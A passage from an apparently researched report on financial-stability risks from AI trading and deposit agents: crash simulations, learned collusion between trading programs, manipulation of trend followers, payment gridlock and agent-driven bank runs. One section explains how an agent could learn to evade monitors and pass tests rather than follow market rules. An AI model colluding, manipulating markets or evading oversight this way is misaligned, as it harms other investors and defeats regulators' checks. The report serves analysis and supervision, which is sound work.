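Kohli's market was also much harder to crash than Wang and Saxena's, partly because Kohli used a square-root price-impact rule, under which four times as many sales move the price only twice as far. Each extra seller moves the price less than the one before, so cascades tend to die out. When Kohli switched to a proportional rule and gave every adviser a risk rule, the worst-case figure rose from about 3% when advisers managed 5% of the market to more than 10% when they managed 20%. Studies of large orders in real markets support the square-root rule, but it may not hold when most bids have disappeared, as they had in 2010.

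Kohli also replayed past crises with the advisers added. If the advisers had managed 10% of the market in 2020, the pandemic crash of about 40% would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the 2008 replay, they made the final low slightly less severe because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached bottom. The replay treats the actual prices as the value of the shares, although those prices already reflect selling by people and older programs. If AI advisers replaced some of those sellers instead of joining them, the extra fall would be smaller.

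### What carries over to real markets

The simulations are more reliable on how a crash develops than on how many agents it takes. Wang and Saxena changed their settings in 14 ways, and each time the large outside sale led to a deeper fall with 400 DeepSeek agents than without them. The number of agents needed for a headline crash was much less consistent.

**Market depth.** Wang and Saxena's basic market resembles a thinly traded stock, where selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In a market five times deeper, the headline crash took 1,500 agents, which they note is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, while the average Robinhood agent account holds around $1,700 in total. Matching the simulated holdings would take roughly 26,000 average accounts, nearly a fifth of Robinhood's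 agent accounts, all invested entirely in that stock. A thinly traded stock can crash with far less money. The 200 agents in the basic market own $6 million of shares, about as much as 3,500 average accounts hold.

The simulated agents all sold within four minutes. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Requiring owners to approve each trade would spread the sales over hours. An alert that triggers every agent as soon as news appears would bring the sales closer together.

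**Identical agents.** Mixing the three models did little to prevent crashes, because all of them sold in response to the headline. Giving agents different instructions helped more. When some were told to act as long-term savers or value investors, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs, but 400 still caused one in every run. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders also prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

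In a real market, a share that falls 10% in minutes for no good reason attracts outside investors looking for a bargain. The simulation has no such investors, which makes its crashes deeper than they might be. But its value traders never run out of money, doubt the asset's value or withdraw, as many real traders did in 2010. When Wang and Saxena doubled the value traders' buying, 200 agents no longer caused a headline crash. When they halved it, with 400 agents, the large outside sale lowered the price by 31.6% instead of 17.3%.

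The agents' behaviour in each market situation is based on only nine answers per model. Wang and Saxena estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the answers at random many times. For the large outside sale with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by between 15.8% and 18.1% in most redraws. For the steady seller with 800 Gemini agents, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0% to 100%, so the figures for Gemini's reactions to price changes are very unreliable.

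The wording of the instructions also mattered. Luna's agents ignored falling prices under the standard instructions, but when some were told to follow trends, a group of 400 Luna agents turned the steady sale into a crash in every run. A bank that tested Luna with only one set of instructions could therefore misjudge how its customers' agents would behave.

Tests based on past events can also make a model look calmer than it would be in a new crisis, because the model may recognise the event. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini the false 2013 tweet about an attack on the White House, it sold in 28% of its decisions, and many of its other answers identified the hoax. When they replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

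Records of real trading could settle some of these questions. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, none of the studies it reviewed had measured herding among agents in live markets. Few agents may yet have enough freedom to make such measurements possible. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported on an October survey of British financial firms. Of the firms that answered in full, 46% used agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

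### The central banks' own simulation

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is building a simulated market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) compares simulated portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that run on large language models (LLMs). Both kinds face the same conditions so that researchers can identify what makes the LLM managers' decisions more similar or more varied.

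The Bank of England told Parliament in April that the tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026). Breeden said in June that the work could also test remedies, such as writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives or setting a market-wide limit that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

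The project was still under way in late November, and BIS had not published any findings. Because the project studies how managers divide money between investments over time, its results may be more relevant to herding over days or weeks than to crashes that take four minutes.

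## Trading strategies that meet their objective and harm the market

When 400 of Wang and Saxena's agents deepened a crash, the agents' owners ended up worse off, so they would have had a reason to change the agents. Owners have no such reason if their agents make a profit while harming the market. Trial-and-error training can produce profitable but harmful strategies even if nobody designs them.

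### What the objective leaves out

Developers usually train or instruct a trading agent to make money for its owner, perhaps within a risk limit. A regulator would also subtract the harm its trades do to others:

owner's objective = expected profit

regulator's objective = expected profit − weight × expected harm to others

Harm here means damage such as forced sales, higher trading costs or prices that reflect less information. It doesn't include every counterparty's loss, because traders lose money in healthy markets too.

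Suppose an agent can earn $100,000 from a strategy that harms nobody, or $110,000 from one that sets off forced sales and costs other investors $500,000. The owner's objective gives no weight to other investors' losses, so an agent that picks the second strategy for the extra $10,000 is doing what its developers asked. A regulator that counts a dollar of those losses the same as a dollar of profit would find the second strategy $490,000 worse. Any weight above 0.02 on those losses would reverse the agent's choice.

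The agent accounts for some of its effect on the market. If its purchases push up the price, it pays more for the shares it buys, so it will limit that effect when doing so saves its owner money.

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 speech on AI trading, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, noted that human traders also have an incentive to ignore the harm to others. But they may hold back for fear of losing their jobs or going to prison. Those risks influence a program's trading only if somebody builds them into its training or instructions.

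### Why it pays to hold back

Traders can profit at the market's expense through tacit collusion, in which rivals compete less aggressively without agreeing to. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a research review, calls this the leading concern about agents that learn to trade. The main evidence from securities trading is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025).

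In the simulated market, each round has a new asset that expires when the round ends. Two speculators know what the asset will be worth. Noise traders also take part, as do investors who ignore the news and buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, without knowing who placed which.

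Suppose the asset is usually worth $100, but both speculators learn that it will be worth $106 this time. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

| What the speculators do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 200 | $104.00 | $400 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 150 | $103.00 | $450 |
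| Only one holds back | 225 and 150 | $103.75 | $506 and $338 |

Both traders do better if both hold back from competing, but either can gain $56 by competing for one round while the other holds back. If the other then competes for the next two rounds, the first trader loses about $50 in each, which outweighs the gain. Human cartels usually need to talk to set up an arrangement like this.

### How the programs learned to punish

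Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. With 15 order sizes, ten possible values and 31 possible prices, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the program updates one of them:

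new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first, the programs choose order sizes at random. Over time, they increasingly choose the size with the highest estimate. They can't communicate, and they have no information about whom they are trading against.

When noise traders placed only small orders, heavy orders looked best to each program early on, because the other program was still choosing at random. Once both programs traded heavily, their profits fell and so did their estimates for heavy orders. Eventually, small orders had the higher estimate after any round in which the price moved only moderately. Small orders kept the next price move moderate too, so both programs kept placing them. After a large price move, heavy orders still had the higher estimate.

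This pattern works like a threat. When the researchers made one program place a heavier order for a single round, its profit rose and the other's fell. In the next round, both traded heavily and earned less than usual. Economists call this punishment, although each program only chose the order with the highest number in its table. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the information the programs received.

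With that information, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, or three-quarters of the way to what a perfect cartel would earn. In the example above, each speculator would trade 175 shares and make a profit of $437.50. The price would rise by $3.50 instead of $4, so it would reflect 58% of the news instead of 67%.

In the study's units, each program earned an average of about 54, while the investors who ignored the news lost about 108 in total. If the programs had competed, these investors would still have lost about 98. Most of their loss therefore came from trading against better-informed traders, and less than a tenth came from collusion.

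### How a shared learning bias had the same effect

When noise traders placed orders about a thousand times as large, neither program could infer much from the previous price about what the other had done, and punishment no longer worked. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, because both had learned to avoid large orders.

Suppose noise traders happen to buy 500 shares in the example above, which raises the price by another $5. A speculator who bought 150 shares loses $300, while one who bought 225 loses $619. After an unlucky loss like this, a program sharply lowers its estimate for the larger order and stops choosing it, so the estimate is never corrected. A lucky profit has no such lasting effect, because the program repeats the order, gets more ordinary results and corrects its estimate.

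Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and call the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence". When they made one program trade more heavily in this noisy market, the other did not respond. Each program could have earned more by trading heavily, but neither had learned that. The harm came from both programs having the same bias, as with the shared errors of language models.

Collusion was weakest at intermediate levels of noise. More collusion meant lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger gaps between price and value, whether the collusion came from punishment or bias.

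### What planning adds

Holding back makes prices less accurate, but it doesn't by itself cause a crash. The same three researchers have also studied a strategy that could cause one. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Goldstein (2026) describes the programs in the first study as reactive, because they only adjust to past results. The programs in the second study use "AI planning", which gives them some structure for anticipating events, including how an order today will change the situation they face later.

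This matters when some investors follow trends, because their buying can raise the price and prompt more buying, much as forced selling can prompt more selling. If each rise leads them to buy enough to cause a further rise half as large, an initial $1 rise grows to $2. A planning program can take those later purchases into account before it places its first order.

When the asset's value rose in the simulations, the programs bought enough to push the price well above the new value. They then sold, and the price fell back. The programs profited at the trend followers' expense, again without communicating. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulation. In slides for the same conference, Goldstein calls the fall a "crash-like reversal".

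The result depends on who else is in the market. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, an abstract of the second study, the model includes trend followers, a few informed speculators and arbitrageurs who face limits on their trading. Without the trend followers, nobody would push the price further. Arbitrageurs with unlimited money could sell as soon as the price rose above the asset's value. The danger should therefore be greatest when many investors are buying because the price is rising and those who think it is too high have run out of money to bet against it. Goldstein's paper reports that volatility and fragility increase but gives no figure for either.

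Language models can have a similar effect. *Machine Spirits* tested 15 of them and found that models could make prices more volatile while increasing their own profits. In a simulation in *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), investors using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, withdrew too much money from a fund when there was a risk of default.

Higher volatility is not always harmful. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025) modelled a market in which a Q-learning trader made prices more volatile but left investors better off on average when the other investors had a strong need to share risk, because it gave them someone to trade with. A regulator that penalised volatility would discourage this useful trading too.

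### Hall's warning about profiting from instability

In the 2024 speech, Hall imagined an AI trader called Flo that makes money by predicting what other traders will do, rather than what an asset is worth. If Flo predicts that a fund will keep selling an underpriced share, it sells too, pushing the price further below the share's value. Flo may profit most on days when others are forced to trade, so training that rewards profit could teach it to make such days more likely or more severe.

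Hall warned that this behaviour might appear only when a shock hit, and therefore wanted stress tests designed to detect a tendency to amplify shocks. The speech was a thought experiment about future systems. It drew on an earlier version of the study by Dou and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence of collusion.

One of Hall's proposals was to train agents on market rules, much as Anthropic had trained a language model on a written "constitution" in 2022. Regulators or exchanges could make their rule books a required part of the training. Hall expected that each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own model and keep repeating the training so that the model didn't forget them.

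It is hard to make an agent follow the rules rather than just avoid getting caught. Suppose the $110,000 strategy in the first example breaks a rule, the fine is $100,000 and the regulator catches 5% of offenders. The expected fine is $5,000, which is less than the extra $10,000 the strategy earns. If the regulator caught more than 10%, this strategy would no longer pay, but a version that was harder to detect still might. A penalty during training has the same weakness if it applies only to what a monitor detects. In a test, an agent that only avoids detection can also behave exactly like one that follows the rules, if it expects the test to catch violations.

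In November 2026, Hall warned again that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month also examined what could happen when agents at different institutions interact.

### Would it happen in a real market?

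**Learning time.** Dou and colleagues' programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during New York trading hours, that would take 3.4 to about 8,500 years, and no real market stays the same that long. The researchers point out that hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets first. But a firm has to guess how its rivals behave to build such a simulation, and what its program learns there may not work against the real rivals.

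*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study by Frick in which a modern method needed much less training than Q-learning to reach prices above the competitive level. That study concerned sellers pricing a product, which is an easier problem than trading on news in a noisy market.

New competitors can make collusion harder to sustain because each speculator has more to gain by abandoning it. In the example, a speculator that did so could raise its profit for that round by about 12% if there were two speculators, and nearly triple it if there were nine. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion weakened as the number of programs rose towards nine, although in the quiet market the decline began only from four programs. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites one model in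 which five competitors were enough to restore competitive prices, and other work in which adding agents did not always do so.

A newcomer could probably break up the biased kind of collusion more easily, because the existing programs would not punish it for trading heavily. But it would need information as good as theirs, which only a few firms may have.

The extra profits persisted when Dou and colleagues varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. Giving future profits less weight weakened collusion in the quiet market but made little difference in the noisy one. Research on product pricing has found that results depend more on such settings. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, reports that profits fell when programs could choose from more finely spaced prices. It also describes a deep-learning method that learned to collude faster than ordinary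 Q-learning but ended up with lower profits.

None of these studies identifies learned collusion in a live securities market. Such collusion would be hard to find because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein considers the simulations credible because a program, unlike a person in an experiment, doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. That argument supports the results about the programs more than the results about the market, because the researchers had to simplify the market.

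In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* later said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI.

### Collusion without an agreement

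Competition authorities look for messages between rivals or other evidence of shared intent, because people find it hard to collude without communicating. The programs in these experiments left no such evidence. An investigator would find that two firms had each bought 175 shares instead of 200, and that their developers had asked the programs only to seek profit.

The trades alone wouldn't prove much either. Even competing speculators in the example stop buying at $104, although they know the asset is worth $106, because buying more would reduce their own profit. To show that 175 shares was too few, the investigator would have to know how many a competitive firm would have bought, which depends on what each firm knew then.

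Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" when traders have made no agreement and intend no wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues instead count behaviour as collusion if traders earn more than they would under competition and each could gain for a while, at the others' expense, by deviating from it. They acknowledge that the biased kind might not count as collusion under a definition used in earlier research on product pricing. Brown's objection is a good reason not to treat the firms as a criminal cartel, but it doesn't change how much other investors lose.

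Rules against manipulation that depend on a trader's intent raise a similar problem. Prosecutors could charge Sarao over orders that he meant to cancel. A table of 46,500 estimates contains no such intention, and its developers may not have known what strategy it would produce. A firm that sees what the strategy does and keeps using it has a weaker excuse. Hall argues that managers remain responsible for a complex model because they chose to use it, even if it behaves differently from the simplified explanation they relied on.

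Supervisors could test how trading programs behave instead of looking for intent. With access to two firms' programs, they could repeat the experiment in which one program trades heavily for a round and see whether the other punishes it. This test would reveal collusion based on punishment but not the biased kind, in which the other program doesn't react.

Supervisors could also limit how much past information a program may use, which might prevent punishment. But Dou and colleagues warn that this could strengthen the learning bias, so the programs would keep holding back for a different reason.

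## Payment shortfalls, deposit runs and fund redemptions

Crashes and collusion work through market prices. Financial trouble can also spread directly between institutions that owe each other money, or from customers to a bank or fund that promises to pay them on demand.

### How payments between banks can stop

Banks settle large payments with one another through systems such as Fedwire in the United States. To send a payment, a bank needs money in its account at the central bank. It can borrow this money for the day by putting up collateral, which it then can't use for anything else. Funding its payments with money received from other banks costs nothing, so every bank has a reason to wait for incoming payments before it pays.

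Suppose bank A owes $100 million to bank B, B owes $100 million to C, and C owes $100 million to A. Each has $20 million in its account. None can pay, although each expects to receive as much as it owes. This is called gridlock, and it can happen to solvent banks.

An $80 million loan to any one of the three would let them all pay. If A borrows the money, it can pay B, B can pay C, and C can pay A, which then repays the loan. Each has $20 million again, and one short loan has settled $300 million of payments. Software with access to all three payments could also offset them against each other without a loan.

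The banks could even settle their debts on their own by paying in instalments. A sends its $20 million to B, B sends $40 million to C, C sends $60 million to A, and after four more transfers nobody owes anything. But this works only if the banks are willing to empty their accounts. If each keeps its $20 million for emergencies, no payments are made.

Borrowing has a similar problem. Suppose the loan costs $3,000, and each of the three banks loses $2,000 if its payment waits until the afternoon. Each bank would rather wait and hope that another one borrows first. If all three wait, together they lose $6,000 to avoid a cost of $3,000. *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks* (2026) examines delays by banks that could pay.

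### AI agents as cash managers

Banks already automate simple payment decisions with fixed rules. In the BIS working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a language model could make harder decisions. They described a bank's situation to OpenAI's o3 model in a few sentences, asked what it would do, and ran each test ten times.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
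|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and owes two payments of $1. An urgent $10 payment may come next. | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and owes $1 and $2. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Pay only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must decide how much money to obtain for the day, at a cost of 1.5%. It owes $5 now and will probably owe an urgent $10 later. Two incoming payments of $5 are each 99% likely. | Obtain $5 | 8 of 10 |

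When the model gave a different answer, it was more cautious. Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model came close to prudent banking practice, and that banks could automate routine cash management if a person continues to oversee it.

A precaution that is prudent for one bank can cause gridlock if every bank takes it. When the researchers lowered the chance of the urgent payment to one in 1,000 in a variation on the first test, the model still delayed both small payments in seven of ten runs. Delaying them makes sense only if delaying the urgent payment would cost at least 1,000 times as much. The prompt gave no costs, so the model's choice may reflect an assumption like this. But if the agents at A, B and C all held back money for such an unlikely emergency, the three banks would remain gridlocked.

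The third test shows a different weakness, a miscalculated risk. Starting with $5, the bank can make the urgent $10 payment only if both incoming payments arrive, so the chance that it needs to pay and can't is about 1.8%. The summary of the model's reasoning covers only the case in which both incoming payments fail, and gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.045%. Obtaining $5 was probably still the cheapest choice, because another $5 would have cost more than the small risk it removed.

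More importantly, the researchers set the 99% figure, but in a real payment system the chance that money arrives depends on how cautious the other banks are. If every agent obtains as little money as possible because it expects to use payments from the others, those payments may not arrive.

In another test, an agent running on GPT-5 answered multiple-choice questions about cash management in an online form. It tended to ask for a person when something looked wrong, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million. This could help against fraud but would do little against gridlock, in which every payment looks normal.

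All these tests involved a single agent. Aldasoro and Desai list synchronised behaviour among similar systems as a risk but leave interaction between agents to later research. Desai and four co-authors have since studied that interaction in *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026).

Payment problems can also frighten a bank's customers. *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (2026) proposes a simulation in which customers who experience outages lose trust in their bank, avoid the failing payment channel and, in extreme cases, move their deposits elsewhere.

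### Why a run can make sense for each depositor

A bank makes long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. It keeps some cash for ordinary withdrawals, but if too many customers withdraw at once, it has to sell assets for less than it would eventually receive by holding them.

Suppose two people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank lends out the $200 and will receive $220 if it waits for repayment, but only $120 if it sells the loans today. The depositors get $110 each if both wait and $60 each if both withdraw today. If only one withdraws today, the bank has to sell five-sixths of its loans to pay out the $100, and the other depositor eventually gets about $37 from the remaining sixth.

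| One depositor's choice | If the other stays | If the other withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $110 | $37 |
| Withdraw | $100 | $60 |

Each depositor does $10 better by staying if the other stays, and $23 better by withdrawing if the other withdraws. A depositor who wants the highest average payoff should therefore withdraw once the chance of the other withdrawing exceeds 30%. A false rumour is enough to cause a run, even if the loans are sound, if each depositor thinks the other might believe it.

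### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. The next day, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion, according to a Federal Reserve review cited in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

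Over a ten-hour day, $40 billion is about $67 million a minute. Customers withdrew this money using phones and online banking, without AI agents. The bank was unusually exposed because more than 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor. Many of its customers also knew each other or had the same investors, so the warning spread quickly. The bank had real losses on its bonds, but the withdrawals left it no time to raise money.

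### What agents that move deposits would change

Many people leave money in accounts that pay little interest because moving it is a nuisance. A household with $20,000 in such an account could earn $800 a year in one that pays 4%, and an agent could move the money for them. Banks would then have to pay more interest on deposits, and they would lose many of the customers who rarely move their money and so make long-term lending safer.

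The same nuisance also discourages runs. In the table above, a depositor who withdraws from a healthy bank gives up $10. In practice, they could move the money to another bank that pays the same return and lose only the time it takes to move it. If they would pay $5 to avoid that trouble, they should withdraw once the chance of the other depositor leaving exceeds 17%. An agent that moves the money without any trouble or charge lowers this threshold to zero, so the depositor should withdraw if there is any chance that the other will.

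Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits and $1 billion in cash, and agents manage a tenth of the deposits. If the agents share a trigger, such as moving the money when the bank's share price falls 20% in a day, such a fall would use up all the bank's cash before any human customer reacted. The bank would then have to borrow or sell assets, and forced sales can lower asset prices for other banks. A false report of such a fall would have the same effect, and moving the money by mistake would cost each owner very little.

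Agents could also react to each other's withdrawals. In Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model, agents that follow one another more closely under stress start to move together even if no outside event has affected all of them.

**Action at any hour.** In 2023, most people slept through the night between the announcement and the run, and the night between the run and the bank's closure. Where instant payments are available, agents could move money overnight or at the weekend, when a bank has fewer staff working and may find it harder to sell assets or borrow.

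If a rumour sets off withdrawals and then turns out to be false, the bank can't take back money that has reached another bank. It has to persuade customers to return it. In the IMF note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) consider the main danger of agentic payments to be adaptive systems making irreversible payments without proper controls. They also warn that agents may behave in correlated ways, though they describe adoption as early and limited.

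Agents could also make some runs less likely. An agent that reads a bank's accounts carefully might dismiss a rumour that would frighten the depositor it acts for. Even then, whether it should leave the money in the bank depends on what it expects other depositors and their agents to do.

### A simulated bank run with language models

Fu and colleagues simulated one bank with 15 depositors, all played by copies of the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor gave a probability that it would withdraw, which the program used to decide whether it did. The bank paid withdrawals from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. Depositors could see the bank's finances from the previous round but couldn't communicate.

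Fu and colleagues tested seven models in five trials each. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 trials (77%), although it would have survived if no one had withdrawn their money. It failed in every trial with four of the models and in none with a DeepSeek model.

The researchers then let depositors commit to leaving their money in the bank for a while. The program enforced these promises, though some arrangements allowed a depositor to leave after giving notice. The bank failed in 16 runs when it paid depositors to commit, ten when it asked them to commit without payment, and nine when depositors organised themselves into a coalition. Payment did less well partly because the promised money added to the bank's debts, so the bank made few offers. Early commitments helped. Across the experiment's bank-run and lending games, the institution usually survived when depositors or lenders had committed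 more than 45% of the money within three rounds.

Real banks would fail far less often than this. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose finances that made the bank safe if depositors cooperated and fragile if they didn't, and their game has no deposit insurance or central bank. In a test of four models, a bank with better finances still failed in 17 of 20 runs.

### The ECB's fund redemption experiment

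Investment funds can suffer runs as well. When investors redeem their shares, or sell them back to the fund, the fund often has to sell assets to pay them. Suppose investors redeem $20 million from a $100 million fund at the day's official price, and the fund sells assets for 2% less than that price to pay them. The sales cost the fund about $400,000. The remaining investors bear all of that loss, which is about 0.5% of their holdings. This gives each investor a reason to leave before the others.

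*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, describes how AI investors behaved in a game of this kind. Each investor independently decided whether to redeem its shares in a mutual fund. The researchers varied the economic fundamentals, meaning how well the fund's investments were likely to do, and compared investors that used Q-learning with others that ran on a large language model.

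In the benchmark from economic theory, a fund with weak enough fundamentals fails whatever investors do, so everyone should redeem. If fundamentals are strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone redeems, so nobody should. In between, either everyone stays or everyone redeems, and both outcomes are stable because each investor does what they expect the others to do.

| Fundamentals | Theory | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
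|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | All redeem | All redeem | Redeem most often |
| Intermediate | All stay or all redeem | All redeem | Split, and hard to predict |
| Strong | None redeem | All redeem | None redeem |

When fundamentals were strong, all of the Q-learning investors redeemed, though the benchmark was for none to do so. The LLM investors matched the benchmark in that case but differed from it when fundamentals were intermediate. Some redeemed and others stayed, whereas theory predicts that either all redeem or all stay.

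### Why the two kinds of investor behaved differently

The Q-learning investors redeemed too much because of a learning bias like the one that made Dou and colleagues' trading programs avoid large orders. The bias is called the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose redeeming always pays $1, while staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults. Staying is worth $1.80 on average. If a program starts with that estimate and gives it the same weight as the latest result, one default lowers the estimate to $0.90. That is less than the $1 from redeeming, so the program switches to redeeming.

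If many programs learn that staying in a fund is a bad choice, this starts to become true, because their redemptions weaken the fund for anyone who stays. As Anand and colleagues point out, the programs then coordinate on an outcome that makes them all worse off. In contrast, the trading programs' bias raised their profits, because it made them all trade less.

The LLM investors did not learn by trial and error, so past defaults couldn't make them more cautious. Their difficulty was predicting what the others would do. Although they were identical and had the same instructions, they formed different beliefs when fundamentals were at an intermediate level. Neither theory nor the prompt gave them a reason to prefer one of the two stable outcomes. The researchers identified these beliefs by having a language model analyse each investor's written reasoning, which may not fully reflect why the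 investor made its choice.

When each LLM investor also received its own slightly inaccurate information about fundamentals, their beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to this information. More predictable investors don't necessarily make a fund safe, because they could all choose to redeem.

Language models never redeemed from a strong fund but ruined Fu and colleagues' bank in most runs. These results are compatible because the bank was in the intermediate range, where its survival depended on what depositors expected of each other. Its depositors could also see its finances get worse from one round to the next. The LLM investors may have stayed in the strong fund partly because their training data included the economics of bank runs. A customer's agent would have to work out for itself whether a real bank was strong, perhaps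 from a few news reports.

The Q-learning result depends on how the programs learned. Nobody would train a household's banking agent by letting it lose deposits repeatedly. But a firm could train a cash-management program on simulated crises, and if the simulation included too many defaults, the program might learn to withdraw too soon.

### Barr's warning

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led its review of Silicon Valley Bank, discussed AI agents and bank runs in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 (Barr, 2026, *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). He said that agents might notice a difference in interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*). He also thought even properly authorised agents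 could overwhelm traditional safeguards (Reuters, 2026, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*). A run could take minutes, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提*).

The warning about runs is a forecast, and none of these reports describes a run that agents caused. But Barr said large banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts, without any way to verify that the customer had authorised them. During a run, a bank would have to decide within seconds whether thousands of such requests were genuine. If it blocked them all, it would stop some customers from using their own money and might look as if it was running out of cash.

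Barr called for banks to check customers' consent to specific actions, and for technical limits on what agents can do. He also wanted both rules and values to constrain agents' behaviour. Better consent checks would stop impostors but would not slow a run in which every customer really wants to withdraw their money.

Reuters also reports that 87% of the people the Fed surveyed for its latest *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a salient risk. This finding only weakly supports the warning about runs, because the worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a possible fall in share prices.

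### What could slow or prevent a run

Deposit insurance removes the main reason to run. If the state guarantees each depositor's $100, the one who stays gets at least $100 whatever the other does, so withdrawing is never better. Agents could strengthen this protection by spreading $1 million over four American banks, which would bring all of it under the insurance limit. But insurance doesn't stop an agent from moving money to earn more interest, and it does little for a company that keeps $50 million in one account to pay its staff. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US authorities also protected its uninsured depositors, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand.

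Withdrawal limits give a bank time. If the bank with $10 billion in deposits and $1 billion in cash let customers transfer only 5% of their money a day, it would lose at most $500 million a day, so its cash would last two days even if everyone tried to leave. But people need their money for rent and wages. A limit that applies only in an emergency can also start the run it should prevent, because an agent that expects the limit has a reason to withdraw first. A permanent limit, or an account that always requires notice, avoids this problem. The coalitions in Fu and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, by tying up deposits before panic set in.

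Funds can also charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets. In the example above, a 2% charge on the $20 million would cover the $400,000 and remove the advantage of leaving first. Boris Vujčić, the vice-president of the European Central Bank, gave a warning about funds' AI investments, EconoTimes reported. He said redemptions and forced sales could add to market pressure, especially if the funds were concentrated or leveraged.

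Central banks can lend to a solvent bank that is short of cash, much as a loan to bank A ended the gridlock. They normally require collateral, which staff have to value and transfer first. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged far too little in advance to cover its withdrawals. If withdrawals ran at $67 million a minute, a bank with $1 billion in cash would have about 15 minutes to arrange a loan. The bank would therefore have to pledge collateral beforehand, and the central bank would have to be able to lend at night and at weekends if agents can withdraw then.

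For now, the biggest obstacle to a run by agents may be that few people let them move large sums. Davidovic and Tourpe note that people typically still review and complete purchases that an agent has prepared. Robinhood's agent accounts hold an average of about $1,700, which suggests that customers who do delegate have started with small sums.

That caution may not last, and it may fade first among large uninsured depositors, where it matters most. A company with millions in uninsured deposits has more to gain from an agent that watches its bank overnight than a household whose savings are fully insured. A bank could estimate this risk by finding out how much of its uninsured deposits AI agents can move and which signals prompt them to do so. Anand and colleagues similarly suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI.

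## What trading rules require of people

Regulators have written far more detailed rules for automated trading than for agents that move deposits. Many of the trading rules followed the Flash Crash and deal with conventional algorithms, but they also apply to AI. The table shows which of the four human roles the trading rules require.

| Rules | Approve each order? | Watch live? | Be able to stop trading? | Answer for it afterwards? |
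|---|---|---|---|---|
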